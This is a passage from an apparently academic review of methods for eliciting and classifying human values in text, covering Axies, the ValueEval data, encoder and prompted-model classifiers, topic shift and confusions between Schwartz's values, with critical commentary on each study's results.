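Liscio and colleagues conclude that Axies gives consistent results whoever applies it. To test this, they checked whether annotators chose values from the two groups' lists for the same opinions. An opinion counted as expressing a value if at least two of its three annotators chose that value. For a pair of values, one from each list, they divided the number of opinions that expressed both by the number that expressed at least one. If 20 opinions express economic prosperity, 25 express economic security and 15 express both, the result is 15/30, or 0.5.

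For each survey, every value on one list had some overlap with a value on the other. Some matches were obvious from the names, but others were less so. For example, planning for rainy days on the first energy list corresponded to technical reliability on the second, because both involve preparing for unforeseen events. Fairness on the second list was split between equal opportunities and regional benefits on the first.

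This supports a weaker conclusion than the one the researchers draw, because a single shared opinion is enough for some overlap and they ran no statistical test of consistency. They acknowledge that this finding needs better experiments.

The two groups were also very similar. All six annotators were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers aged 20 to 35 who worked on values and lived in the Netherlands. Each group had one member with a background in policy and two computer scientists. Any agreement between them does not show that a group of farmers or pensioners from Súdwest-Fryslân would have written the same list.

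The choice of annotators matters because they decided what went on the list. Residents gave their opinions in the surveys, but the annotators inferred the values behind those opinions, named those values and decided which ones to merge. In his dissertation, Liscio criticises general lists because experts drew them up without the active participation of the people concerned. Axies only partly avoids this problem, because residents had no chance to object if their concern disappeared in a merger.

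Asking residents to review a draft would improve the list, and Liscio and colleagues suggest repeating the two phases with feedback in between. They also warn that a list applies only to the people whose opinions went into it. For instance, the lockdown survey collected the general public's views, so the values identified from it might not be adequate for health-care workers.

The experiments do not show how much the language processing contributed. They had no comparison group that read randomly chosen opinions, so the lists might have been just as good without farthest-first traversal. The number of values can be a practical choice. Later work that estimated rankings from the energy survey used only five values.

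### Asking people directly

Designers have long involved the people their work affects. Value Sensitive Design is a broad set of methods for building technology that takes account of human values. It starts with a general list of values thought to matter in all design, then uses exercises with the people affected to find out what they prefer. Finally, the designers turn these values into concrete requirements. In one project that Liscio cites, researchers identified the values of people who used a home energy management system by studying their everyday experience of it.

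The main advantage of these exercises is that people can explain what they mean and correct a designer who has misunderstood. The drawback is that someone has to moderate them, which is feasible for a few households but not for 26,000 survey volunteers. Alina Pommeranz and colleagues studied such methods in 2012 and found that abstract values need a specific interpretation in each context and that people need prompts to reflect on them. Axies applies both findings, but its prompts help annotators reflect on other people's values rather than their own.

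### Extracting values from free text

Other researchers have looked for values in text that people wrote without being asked about a particular decision. Ryan Boyd and colleagues (2015) compared values from free text, such as Facebook status updates, with answers to questionnaires like Schwartz's. According to Liscio and colleagues, the values from free text predicted a wider range of real-world behaviour than the questionnaire answers did. Steven Wilson and colleagues (2018) built on this work with an algorithm that uses the judgements of many online workers to arrange values in a hierarchy.

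These methods can find values in ordinary language that a psychologist might have left out. But they aim to produce a general list, so they do not show which values matter to an energy policy. Boyd's result supports learning values from text rather than from questionnaires, but it is not evidence that a separate list for each decision works better than a general one.

Language models have since made it possible to extract values from far more text. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and used a model to remove those that depended mainly on facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described each value it found in these conversations in a few words.

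Most of the study is about the AI's values, not the users'. It counts as an AI value any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply, whether stated or only implied by the advice given. It found 3,307 of these values. The most common, as one would expect of an assistant, were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%.

Huang and colleagues also found 2,483 human values, but to protect users' privacy they counted only those that a user had stated explicitly. In their example, a user choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion says the event should strengthen family bonds. The model records family bonds but does not infer a concern for relatives with less money, even if the user mentions the difference in cost. An Axies annotator could make that inference. With their stricter rule, Huang and colleagues found no human values in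 54.9% of the conversations.

The researchers arranged only the AI values in a hierarchy. A language model turned each value into a vector, and the k-means algorithm sorted the vectors into a chosen number of groups by assigning each one to the nearest group centre. Another model proposed broader categories for neighbouring values, removed duplicates, assigned each value to a category and renamed the categories to fit their contents. Repeating this reduced the 3,307 values to 266 clusters, then 26, and finally five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. The researchers chose to have five top categories in advance, so that number is not a finding. They also reviewed every cluster by hand and rewrote unclear or inaccurate names and descriptions.

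To validate the extraction, six reviewers checked the model's output on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They judged it correct in 98.8% of cases for AI values and 93.8% for human values. These figures are hard to compare with the low kappas for Axies, because the reviewers saw the model's answer and decided whether it was reasonable, which is much easier than independently choosing the same labels. Huang and colleagues did not measure agreement between the reviewers, and the check did not cover the hierarchy. They also acknowledge that Claude may tend to find helpfulness in its own replies.

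Even when the model is identifying an AI's values, it is not always clear whose values it has found. If a user asks Claude for a prayer, the model might record religious devotion as one of Claude's values, although Claude was only writing what the user wanted. An agent trying to learn a user's values from their requests would have the same problem, since people often ask for text on behalf of someone else.

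The hierarchy suggests a way to combine specific and general values. Its lower levels distinguish patient autonomy from team autonomy and learner autonomy, which supports the claim that a value's meaning depends on its context. Huang and colleagues also report that all of Schwartz's values seem to have an equivalent in the hierarchy. If the specific values for each decision belonged to broader categories, researchers could use the specific values to understand that decision and the broader categories to compare it with others.

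The Dutch data suggest that this would only partly work. When Liscio and colleagues compared the labels from the Axies and Schwartz lists, self-direction and universalism each corresponded to several energy values, but stimulation and tradition corresponded to almost none. Most of the overlaps were small. A researcher could perhaps compare how much people care about self-direction in energy policy and in lockdown policy, but would have little basis for doing the same with tradition.

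A language model could now read all 59,461 lockdown opinions, so annotators would no longer have to rely on a sample. It could propose a list of values within hours, and the residents could then decide which ones belong on it.

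## Classifying the values expressed in a text

Once a group has agreed on a list of values, an agent has to work out which of them a person's words express. It usually classifies one sentence at a time. It may assign a sentence one value or several, and often it should assign none, because much of what people write expresses no value. With a list of nineteen values, the agent makes nineteen yes-or-no decisions about every sentence.

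### Three methods applied to one sentence

*Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) quotes an example from the guidelines for labelling a collection of political texts: "We need to do more to protect the environment." Annotators should label this sentence "universalism: nature", Schwartz's name for the value of preserving the natural environment. A program could assign the same label in several ways.

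The simplest uses word lists. Each value v has a list of associated words, and its score is the share of the sentence's words that are on the list:

score(v) = words in the sentence that are on v's list / all words in the sentence

The example has nine words. If "environment" is on the list for nature and "protect" is on the list for security, both values score 1/9, or 0.11, and the program can't choose between them. Anyone can trace a label back to the lists, but the method ignores how words combine. For example, the guidelines assign humility to "We should be happy and satisfied with what we have" because it urges people to be content. If "happy" were on the list for hedonism, the program would count it toward hedonism instead.

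An encoder is a language model that, like Sentence-BERT in Axies, turns a text into a vector, and it takes account of how the words relate to one another. Researchers add a layer that calculates a score z for each value from this vector, then train the whole model on sentences that people have labelled. The formula that reward models apply to the gap between two scores also converts each z to a probability:

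p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the example scores 1.2 for nature and −0.9 for the security of society, the probabilities are 0.77 and 0.29. The program assigns every value whose probability reaches a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 it assigns only nature, and with 0.25 it assigns both. The nineteen probabilities don't have to add up to 1, since a sentence can express several values.

A developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model instead of training an encoder. The developer defines each value in one line and asks the model to name the values expressed in the sentence, or return "NONE". For the example, a capable model would probably return universalism: nature. This method suits lists written for one decision, such as those from Axies, because the developer can change the list by editing the prompt, whereas an encoder would need new labelled sentences. But the model returns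 names rather than probabilities, so the developer has no threshold to adjust.

### The ValueEval data

Researchers compare these methods on ValueEval, a series of public competitions with shared data. In 2023 the texts were arguments, each with a conclusion, a premise and a stance, and the list had twenty values. The 2024 edition used single sentences and Schwartz's nineteen values. Its English version contains 74,231 sentences from 2,648 documents, of which 89% are news articles and the rest political manifestos. About 14% of the sentences were originally in English. The organisers supplied machine translations of the others.

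Researchers train classifiers on 44,758 of the sentences, use another 14,904 to choose settings such as the threshold, and test the classifiers on 14,569 sentences from documents that were not in the training data. The best official English entry in 2024 had a macro-F1 of about 0.28.

Annotators also recorded whether each sentence presents a value as attained or constrained. Yeste and Rosso drop this distinction, so a sentence that praises free speech and one that complains about censorship can get the same label. This is often reasonable for value inference, because someone who complains about losing a freedom probably values it. But the label alone doesn't show that the writer supports the value.

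It may also be unclear whose value a sentence expresses. When a journalist reports a minister's speech, the sentence may express the minister's values rather than the journalist's. A justification that a survey participant writes for their own choice is easier to attribute. Yeste and Rosso intend their classifiers for studying large collections of texts, and warn against using them to profile individuals. Value inference depends on judgements about individuals, so it probably needs a more accurate classifier than research on news trends does.

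### Why sparse labels make the task hard

In the training data, 48.5% of the sentences have no label and 5.9% have more than one. The average is 0.58 labels per sentence out of a possible nineteen, so a program that never assigned a label would get about 97% of the yes-or-no decisions right. Researchers prefer macro-F1 to plain accuracy because such a program would have a macro-F1 of 0.

Some values are also much rarer than others. The security of society appears in 4,006 training sentences and humility in only 107, yet both count equally towards macro-F1. An encoder has few examples of humility to learn from, and its score for that value depends on about 30 test sentences.

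Detecting rare values requires a lower probability threshold. If a value appears in 2% of sentences, a probability of 0.3 is fifteen times the usual rate, but a program with the standard threshold of 0.5 doesn't assign the value. Yeste and Rosso trained the encoder DeBERTa and used the validation sentences to choose a better threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to about 0.3 raised macro-F1 from 0.282 to 0.315, higher than the best competition entry. Choosing the threshold in the same way for another encoder, RoBERTa, raised its score from 0.267 to 0.309. Averaging the probabilities of three versions of DeBERTa gave 0.332, the best result in the study.

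Giving word-list scores to the encoder as extra information raised its score by at most 0.005, about as much as the score varies between training runs of the same model. Word lists work best for values with a distinctive vocabulary, and the encoder already detects those. It scored 0.578 for nature, which appears in only 2% of the test sentences, but 0.218 for freedom of action, which appears in 3.5% and has no distinctive vocabulary.

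A classifier's macro-F1 also depends on how often values appear in the texts. DeBERTa scored 0.320 on the translated sentences and 0.254 on those originally in English, but only 28% of the original English sentences express any value, compared with 54% of the translated ones. When Yeste and Rosso compared samples with similar numbers of values per sentence, DeBERTa no longer scored higher on the translated ones. A score on news articles is therefore at best a rough guide to how well a classifier would do on survey justifications, which people write to give their reasons.

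### Adding context and definitions

A sentence can be hard to interpret on its own. In one test document, a minister argues that maintaining living standards requires immigration. Given only that sentence, an encoder labelled it with benevolence, the value of caring for people one is close to. Given the whole document and two short explanations of another value, the security of society, it chose that label instead, as the annotators had.

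In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested how much each of these additions helps. Every model labeled the same sentences. Its input was either the sentence alone, the sentence with up to two more on each side, or the document. The longest documents exceeded the encoders' limit of 824 tokens (words or pieces of words).

In half of the tests, the models also received two of 58 short entries about the values. Nineteen entries are definitions, 25 are guidelines for annotators, and 14 explain how values differ or relate to one another. Under one guideline, for example, annotators should not use the label for the security of society when a sentence is about an individual's experience of danger. A program retrieved the two entries whose vectors were closest to the vector of the text. When the text was the sentence alone, at least one retrieved entry concerned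 a correct value for 41% of the labelled sentences, compared with 19% when entries were picked at random.

The researchers trained two sizes of a newer DeBERTa encoder, each three times from different random starting points. They also prompted three language models from 2024 and 2025 without any labelled examples: Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), Qwen2.5 with 72 billion and Mistral Large with 123 billion. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

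| Model | Sentence | Sentence + entries | Window | Window + entries | Document | Document + entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, smaller | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.301 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa, larger | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.193 | 0.218 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.216 | 0.241 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

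Without the entries, adding documents raised the encoders' scores by 0.025 and 0.038. It lowered the scores of all three prompted models, though only slightly for Mistral. Yeste and Rosso explain the difference by saying that an encoder can learn during training how to use the extra text, while a prompted model gets no such training and much of the text is irrelevant material that lengthens its prompt. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the larger encoder did so badly with a window of a few sentences.

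The retrieved entries raised every model's score by 0.013 to 0.030, whatever the amount of context. The gain is doubtful only for the larger encoder with documents, where it was statistically significant in just one of the three training runs. The smaller encoder scored higher when the entries were joined to its input (0.314) than with two methods that processed them separately (0.294 and 0.301).

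To find out why the entries helped, the researchers repeated some of the tests with two entries drawn at random from the same 58. When working with documents, Gemma scored 0.181 without entries, 0.182 with random ones and 0.202 with retrieved ones, so it needed entries relevant to the sentence to improve. The smaller encoder scored 0.285, 0.311 and 0.314, so random entries helped it nearly as much as retrieved ones.

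Yeste and Rosso conclude that the encoder benefits from repeated exposure to descriptions of the values during training. That may be right, but varied extra text on any subject might have helped the encoder. Their control does not rule this out, because its random entries were also about values and they did not test random text on another subject.

The gains are small partly because the additions also cause errors. Replacing the sentence with the document changed the smaller encoder's labels for about half of the test sentences. Of these changes, 25% made the labels exactly right, but 18% replaced a fully correct set with a wrong one. For retrieved entries, the figures were 23% and 20%. For example, the explanations of security that helped with the minister's sentence led the encoder to wrongly add the security label to another sentence in the same document, about how to handle irregular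 arrivals.

Even the best score in the table, 0.314, is low. If precision and recall were equal, about 69% of the labels the classifier assigned would be wrong, and it would miss about 69% of the correct ones. Scores also vary a lot between values. The best score by any model was 0.594 for nature and 0.450 for the security of society, but only 0.212 for freedom of action. If an agent counted these labels in what people wrote about face masks, it might misjudge how those people rank freedom and safety because freedom is harder to detect.

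### Larger models and more training

Size did not make up for a lack of training. The smaller DeBERTa, with 184 million parameters, scored higher than both the larger DeBERTa and Mistral, which has 123 billion, in every column of the table. When the prompt included the document, Qwen scored lower than Gemma, which is a sixth of its size.

These results compare encoders trained on sentences from the same collection with prompted models given only definitions. Yeste and Rosso treat the prompted models' scores as a minimum, since labelled examples or step-by-step reasoning might improve them.

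In their single-sentence study, Yeste and Rosso did give labelled examples to four smaller models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The best, Gemma 2, scored 0.233 with twenty examples in its prompt and 0.236 after training on the full set, still below the best single encoder's 0.320. However, the researchers compressed the models to fit on an inexpensive graphics card and trained only a small number of added parameters, which may have lowered their scores. The style of the instructions also affected results, with Ministral's score on the validation sentences ranging from 0.087 to 0.177.

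Large prompted models did much better on the 2023 arguments. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) combined a trained model with a prompted one in *EAVIT*. They trained Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, to name the values in an argument and explain each choice. Because some values were rare in the training data, they had another language model write about 8,000 more examples, many of them for those values.

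Their program runs the trained model five times on each argument. It accepts the values that appear in most of the answers and rejects those that appear in few or none. It sends the doubtful ones to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with definitions of only those values. On average, 3.3 of the twenty values are doubtful, so GPT-4o needs about 450 tokens per argument instead of 2,400.

| Method on the 2023 arguments | F1 |
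|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, all values in one prompt | 0.52 |
| Best competition entry | 0.56 |
| Llama 2, trained by Zhu and colleagues | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning about one value at a time | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 and GPT-4o combined | 0.69 |

Without any training on the task, GPT-4o did better than an ordinary trained encoder. Yeste and Rosso found the reverse with other prompted models on the 2024 sentences. The scores are not comparable, because the texts and the lists of values differ. GPT-4o may be better at this than the models Yeste and Rosso prompted, or arguments may be easier to label than sentences from the news, since each argument gives a reason for a position. Survey justifications also give reasons, so the 2023 results may be the better guide to how well an agent could read them. All of these language models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may score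 higher.

### Filtering sentences and grouping values

Half of the 2024 sentences express no value, so it might help to set those aside before looking for particular values. Yeste and Rosso trained one encoder to decide whether a sentence expresses any value, and passed the sentences it accepted to another encoder for labelling. The first encoder had an F1 of about 0.73, and they conclude that a program can reliably detect whether a single sentence expresses a value. This seems too generous to me, because a program that accepted every sentence would have an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 1.

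The filter did not improve the labels. Macro-F1 was 0.302 with the filter and 0.316 for an encoder that used the same information without one. This may be partly because the encoder that labeled the filtered sentences had trained only on sentences that express a value. But any strict filter can also miss values, because later steps cannot recover those in the sentences it rejects. If a filter accepts 90% of the sentences that express freedom, and the next program detects freedom in half of those, together they find only 45% of the sentences that express it. The filter may also remove some false labels, but in this experiment that was not enough to compensate.

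In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested a filter that let the program assign a value only if it had first detected that value's broader group. They used eight overlapping groups, including the four from Schwartz's circle. Groups should be easier to detect because each one pools the examples of several values. The average F1 was 0.58 for growth and self-protection, which each cover about half the circle, but only 0.42 for openness to change and conservation. Openness to change appears in only about 8% of the sentences.

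Filtering by group did not reliably improve results either. For the growth values, for example, the best macro-F1 was 0.271 with the filter and 0.286 without it. These figures come from single training runs, and the researchers are cautious about differences of less than one or two points, but the filter did not consistently help elsewhere.

The study also shows that testing only on filtered sentences can overstate a filter's benefit. When the researchers first removed sentences without values and tested only on those that remained, the score for detecting growth and self-protection rose from 0.58 to 0.77 on the validation data. The task was easier because labels are much less sparse once most of the sentences without values are gone. On the complete test set, the score was still 0.58.

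### Using Schwartz's circle

A program can also use Schwartz's theory to adjust its labels without ruling any value out. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, place the nineteen values at equal intervals around a circle and define the distance between values i and j as

d(i, j) = (2/19) × the smaller number of steps between i and j

Neighbouring values are 0.11 apart. Freedom of action and the security of society are eight steps apart, which gives a distance of 0.84. The program treats any pair more than 0.75 apart as opposites.

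It then looks at possible sets of labels and chooses the one with the highest score. Each label contributes a margin, which measures how far its probability p is above its threshold t:

margin = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

The program adds a small bonus for each pair of values within two steps of each other. It subtracts 0.2 for each pair of opposites and 0.02 for each label after the first.

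Suppose a justification about masks clearly expresses the security of society, and the probability that it also expresses freedom of action is 0.32, with a threshold of 0.30. An ordinary classifier would assign both values. The program leaves out freedom of action because its margin is only 0.09, less than the 0.22 penalty for adding it. If the probability were 0.40, the margin would be 0.44 and the program would keep both labels.

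With this adjustment, DeBERTa assigned fewer wrong values from the far side of the circle. Macro-F1 stayed about the same, but the researchers had selected the settings to ensure that. Neither a random order of the values nor distances based on how often values occur together had the same effect, which suggests that Schwartz's order itself was responsible. Using the circle during training gave limited gains, no larger than those from a random order. Describing the circle in a prompt changed Qwen2.5's answers, but the model did not match the adjusted DeBERTa.

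The adjustment could be useful if confusing two neighbouring values does less harm than confusing opposites. It is riskier for inferring how someone ranks values, because a person explaining a hard choice may well mention both conflicting values. Yeste and Rosso penalise opposite values instead of forbidding them because they recognise that real texts express such conflicts. The program might still drop freedom or safety from a justification that weighs one against the other.

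## How value classifiers err

A low macro-F1 shows that a classifier often disagrees with annotators, but not why, and different causes need different remedies. More labelled examples can help with an unfamiliar topic, and better definitions might help to separate two similar values, but neither will settle how to label a sentence that careful readers interpret differently.

### When the topic changes

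People express the same value in different words depending on the subject. Liscio points out that safety is about speed limits and seat belts in a discussion of driving, but about social distancing and face masks in a discussion of COVID-19. A classifier trained only on the driving discussion may not recognise safety in the COVID-19 one.

Liscio and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 with BERT, a 2018 encoder, and 35,108 tweets. The tweets form seven sets: Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the MeToo movement, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, and hateful or offensive messages. Annotators had labelled each tweet with the virtues and vices of the five moral foundations, or as nonmoral. The researchers treated each set in turn as the new topic and trained the classifier in four ways. The table gives the average macro-F1 scores.

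| Training data | Score on the new topic | Score on the other six topics |
|---|---|---|
| The other six topics | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| The new topic only | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| The other six, then the new topic | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| All seven together | 0.53 | 0.66 |

A classifier trained on tweets about six topics scored almost as high on a seventh as one trained only on the seventh. This is partly because some values are rare within a single topic, and the other six supply examples of them. The six topics also supply about six times as many tweets, which may help regardless of subject. On a version of F1 that gives common labels more weight, training on the topic itself was clearly better, at 0.73 against 0.65. Without any training examples from the topic, scores also varied a lot between topics, with 0.75 on the Black Lives Matter tweets but only 0.39 on those about Hurricane Sandy.

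After training on the six other topics, the classifier needed just 10% of the new topic's tweets, about 500 on average, to do as well as one trained from scratch on 90% of them. A municipality might therefore need to label only a few hundred justifications for a new decision, provided it uses the same list of values as earlier ones, as all seven topics did here. If each decision has its own list, as Liscio recommends elsewhere in the dissertation, the texts from earlier decisions will have the wrong labels, which makes them harder to reuse as training data.

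Training on a new topic also made the classifier worse at the old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Macro-F1 on the other six topics fell by 0.07 after training on the Black Lives Matter tweets and by 0.25 after training on the hateful messages, most of which have no moral label. A council that analyses a single survey can ignore this, but it's a problem for a personal assistant that has to understand its user in one kind of decision after another. The developer can avoid it by keeping the old data and training on everything together.

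When a classifier trained on one topic had to label the other six, its most common error was to miss a value. In 42% of its errors, it called a tweet nonmoral although the annotators had given it a moral label, compared with 26% for a classifier trained on those six topics. However the classifier was trained, fewer than 4% of errors confused a virtue with its opposite vice. Someone who writes about a topic the classifier was not trained on is therefore more likely to appear to have no values than to hold the opposite ones.

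### How Tomea compares topics

Liscio and his colleagues developed a method called Tomea to find out what a classifier had learned about each topic. It first uses an existing technique, SHAP, to measure how much each word in a tweet contributes to a label. SHAP removes words in every possible combination and records how the classifier's output changes.

Suppose a tweet consists of "equality now". The classifier gives fairness a probability of 0.80 with both words, 0.60 with "equality" alone, 0.20 with "now" alone and 0.10 with neither. Adding "equality" raises the probability by 0.50 if it comes first and by 0.60 if "now" is already there, so its contribution is the average, 0.55. The contribution of "now" is likewise 0.15, and the two contributions add up to the whole increase of 0.70, from 0.10 to 0.80.

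Tomea adds up each word's contributions over all the tweets on a topic, combining different forms of the same word. It then expresses each total as a number of standard deviations above or below the average total. This produces one lexicon for each value in each topic, so ten virtues and vices and seven topics give 70 lexicons.

For each value, Tomea compares the lexicons of two topics using the n words that appear in both. If a and b are a word's scores in the two topics, the distance is

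m = √(sum of (a − b)² over the shared words) / n

The overall distance between the topics combines the distances for the ten values:

d = √(m₁² + m₂² + … + m₁₀²)

The individual words are often more informative than the distances. "Treason" scored 24.6 for betrayal in the Black Lives Matter tweets but only 2.6 in the All Lives Matter tweets. "Looting" counted towards harm in the All Lives Matter tweets and towards cheating in the election tweets. Influential words for subversion included "overthrow" and "mayhem" in the All Lives Matter tweets, and "encourage" and "defiance" in the Black Lives Matter tweets. Liscio interprets this as one side condemning subversion and the other encouraging it. If so, an agent could not tell from the label alone which side a writer was on.

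The distances are harder to interpret. If every shared word differs by the same amount g, the distance m equals g/√n, where n is the number of shared words, so two topics with four times as many shared words appear half as far apart. Liscio divided by n deliberately, to give topics that share more vocabulary a smaller distance. But the distance then depends on both how many words the topics share and how differently the classifiers use them.

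Liscio and his colleagues also asked 159 crowd workers to judge the lexicons. Each worker saw the ten most influential words for one value in three topics, and decided whether the first topic was more like the second or the third. The rank correlation between their answers and Tomea's distances was 0.4 on average, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was 0.74 for fairness but −0.05 for purity. The workers saw ten words per topic, whereas the distances depend on thousands, so perhaps only a moderate correlation could be expected. The result shows that people's judgments of the word lists partly match Tomea's distances, but not that the lists capture how people in each debate express their values.

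The researchers report a stronger correlation, −0.79, between the distance d and a classifier's macro-F1 on other topics. They conclude that Tomea gives insight into how well a classifier will do outside its own topic. But each classifier had trained on all the other topics before its final training on one, so none of the test topics was new to it. The correlation may show that a classifier forgets less about topics that resemble its latest one. Tomea also needs a trained classifier for each topic it compares, so researchers can't use it to decide whether a new topic needs labelling.

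### Newer tests on unfamiliar text

In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompting a language model works better than training a classifier on unfamiliar text. They prompted GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, to label texts for all the moral foundations at once. For comparison, they used Mformer, a set of encoders that some of the same researchers had previously trained on tweets, news and Reddit comments.

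On those three kinds of text, Mformer was still better. The researchers then tested the programs on four collections of other kinds of text, including short rules of conduct, arguments, and scenarios written by psychologists. They scored each program by the probability that it would give a higher rating to a text that expresses a value than to one that does not. Prompted GPT-4o-mini did best in 12 of the 20 comparisons (five foundations in each collection), ahead of both Mformer and a version of GPT-4o-mini trained on 30,000 labelled examples. Its advantage disappeared on the arguments, the longest texts, where it scored 0.83 for loyalty and Mformer scored 0.85.

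Chen and colleagues found that training GPT-4o-mini on only 50 or 300 examples often made it worse on the new collections than no training. Liscio found that a few hundred examples helped, but his came from the new topic itself, while theirs came from tweets, news and Reddit. A small labelled sample from the decision at hand is probably worth having, but one from elsewhere may make the classifier worse.

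The results for Schwartz's values also favoured prompting. On one collection, trained models were the most accurate on familiar texts, but the two prompted models did best on unfamiliar ones, with 87% of their decisions correct. On two other collections, at least one prompted model beat a trained encoder even on the kind of text the encoder had trained on. Some of this success may come from memory, since most of the collections were public before developers trained the prompted models. Chen and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a collection could partly explain why some sets of values were easier than others. The score they used for the foundations also doesn't depend on the threshold for assigning a label, so a program can score well by ranking texts correctly and still assign too many or too few labels on a new topic, where nobody yet knows how common each value is.

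The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. On Reddit comments, asking about all five moral foundations together, rather than one at a time, raised F1 for authority from 0.21 to 0.43. Zhu and colleagues had found the reverse with twenty values, where GPT-4o did better when it reasoned about each value separately. A developer who moves to a new topic or list of values may need to test the prompt again.

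These tests don't show how well the trained encoders that label news and manifestos work on other kinds of text. Yeste and Rosso warn that their findings might not carry over to social media, debates or long essays, and they leave tests on other collections to future work.

### Confusing neighbouring values

Even on a familiar kind of text, a classifier has to separate values that resemble each other. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) studied this with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Language models ranked the three values that best fitted each text. For example, one text with the reference label self-direction advises people to study and gain knowledge independently. The prompt named the values without defining them, and did not allow the answer that a text expresses no value.

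The researchers tested 21 models and left one out of the main analysis because it often failed to return a usable answer. The other 20 put the reference label first in 68.3% of cases and among their three choices in 89.2%. The best, a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, put it first in 85.9%.

About half of the errors (50.9%) involved a neighbouring value on Schwartz's circle, compared with 24.4% expected by chance. Opposite values accounted for 6.4%, compared with 10.8% by chance. The researchers estimated the chance rates by shuffling each model's wrong answers, which preserved its overall preference for particular labels. Because so few errors involved opposite values, Yeste and Rosso's adjustment to discourage opposite labels could prevent few of them, and its bonus for neighbouring values might even encourage some errors.

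Some confusions ran mostly in one direction, but the models mistook stimulation for hedonism almost as often as the reverse. The table lists four common confusions and the researchers' explanations for them, which are based on texts where at least half of the models made the same mistake.

| Reference label | Wrong label | How often | How often in reverse | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
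| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | Concern for everyone becomes care between individuals |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% | Following a rule becomes the safety it brings |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | An inherited practice becomes obedience |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% | Excitement becomes pleasure |

When someone counts the labels, errors between stimulation and hedonism roughly cancel out, but those between universalism and benevolence do not. The models mistake universalism for benevolence far more often than the reverse. They recognised 81.8% of the benevolence texts and 47.5% of the universalism texts. Given 100 of each, they would label about 111 as benevolence (82 correctly, plus 29 or 30 universalism texts) and only about 50 as universalism. Benevolence would then appear more than twice as common as universalism when the two are equally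 common, and collecting more texts would not correct this. Similarly, in the mask dispute, a person who thinks everybody should obey the same rules might seem to care mainly about safety.

Merging the ten values into Schwartz's four broad groups removes all four confusions in the table and raises accuracy to 82%. Each confused pair belongs to the same group under the researchers' scheme, which puts hedonism with openness to change. But more than half of the original errors remain because they cross a boundary between groups, for instance when a model mistakes protection for domination and labels security as power. The models' answers also remain biased after merging, overstating openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understating conservation by 3.0.

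Individual models differed far more than these averages suggest. One Qwen model labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Models from the same family were hardly more alike than models from different ones. A council that used one model for this year's survey and another for next year's might mistake a difference between the models for a change in residents' values.

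The texts were probably easier to classify than ordinary writing. Chetvergov and colleagues started with 70,649 candidates and had two language models label 43,165 of them. They kept only the 14,516 on which both models chose the same value, then took the highest-scoring 100 for each value. Real texts also often express several values or none. But definitions in the prompt might have prevented some of the confusions, so the study doesn't show how well the tested models could do with better instructions. Doubtful labels alone don't explain the confusions. When the researchers kept only the 611 texts on which two people had also chosen the reference label, the tested models were right 70.6% of the time, and the same patterns remained.

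### When readers disagree

The two people who checked each text had a guide with definitions and examples of the ten values, but they chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts (kappa 0.582). They agreed with the reference label more often than with each other, in 78.1% of judgements. Both chose the same alternative to the reference label for only 13 of the 1,000 texts, so the reference label is probably the best single answer for most of the 1,000.

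Agreement was far lower on justifications from the Dutch energy survey. In *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), five computer science students labeled 50 of them with any number of twenty values. Fleiss' kappa was 0.014, close to chance, although the students agreed fairly well about the topic of each text (0.514). The two studies differed in their instructions as well as in the difficulty of their texts. Chetvergov's annotators had to pick one value, while the students could pick several and were told to give their own perspective. The exact figure means little with so few texts and readers, but an agent would use texts like these to infer residents' values.

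Language models used as annotators can disagree just as sharply. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares the morals that people and GPT-4o drew from stories. GPT-4o labeled 35.9% of the human-written morals as expressing none of Schwartz's ten values, but Gemini labeled only 4.8% that way. Both models found values more often in the morals GPT-4o wrote. A classifier may therefore score better on machine-written sentences than on human-written ones, because people state their values less plainly.

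Chen and colleagues give an example of a debatable error. GPT-4o-mini assigned the label "liberty" to a statement that people should be free to choose their relationships, but the annotators had not, so the label counted as wrong. In Liscio's study of tweets, a label counted as correct if at least half of a tweet's annotators had chosen it. Under every kind of training, at least one annotator agreed with the classifier in more than half of the cases counted as errors.

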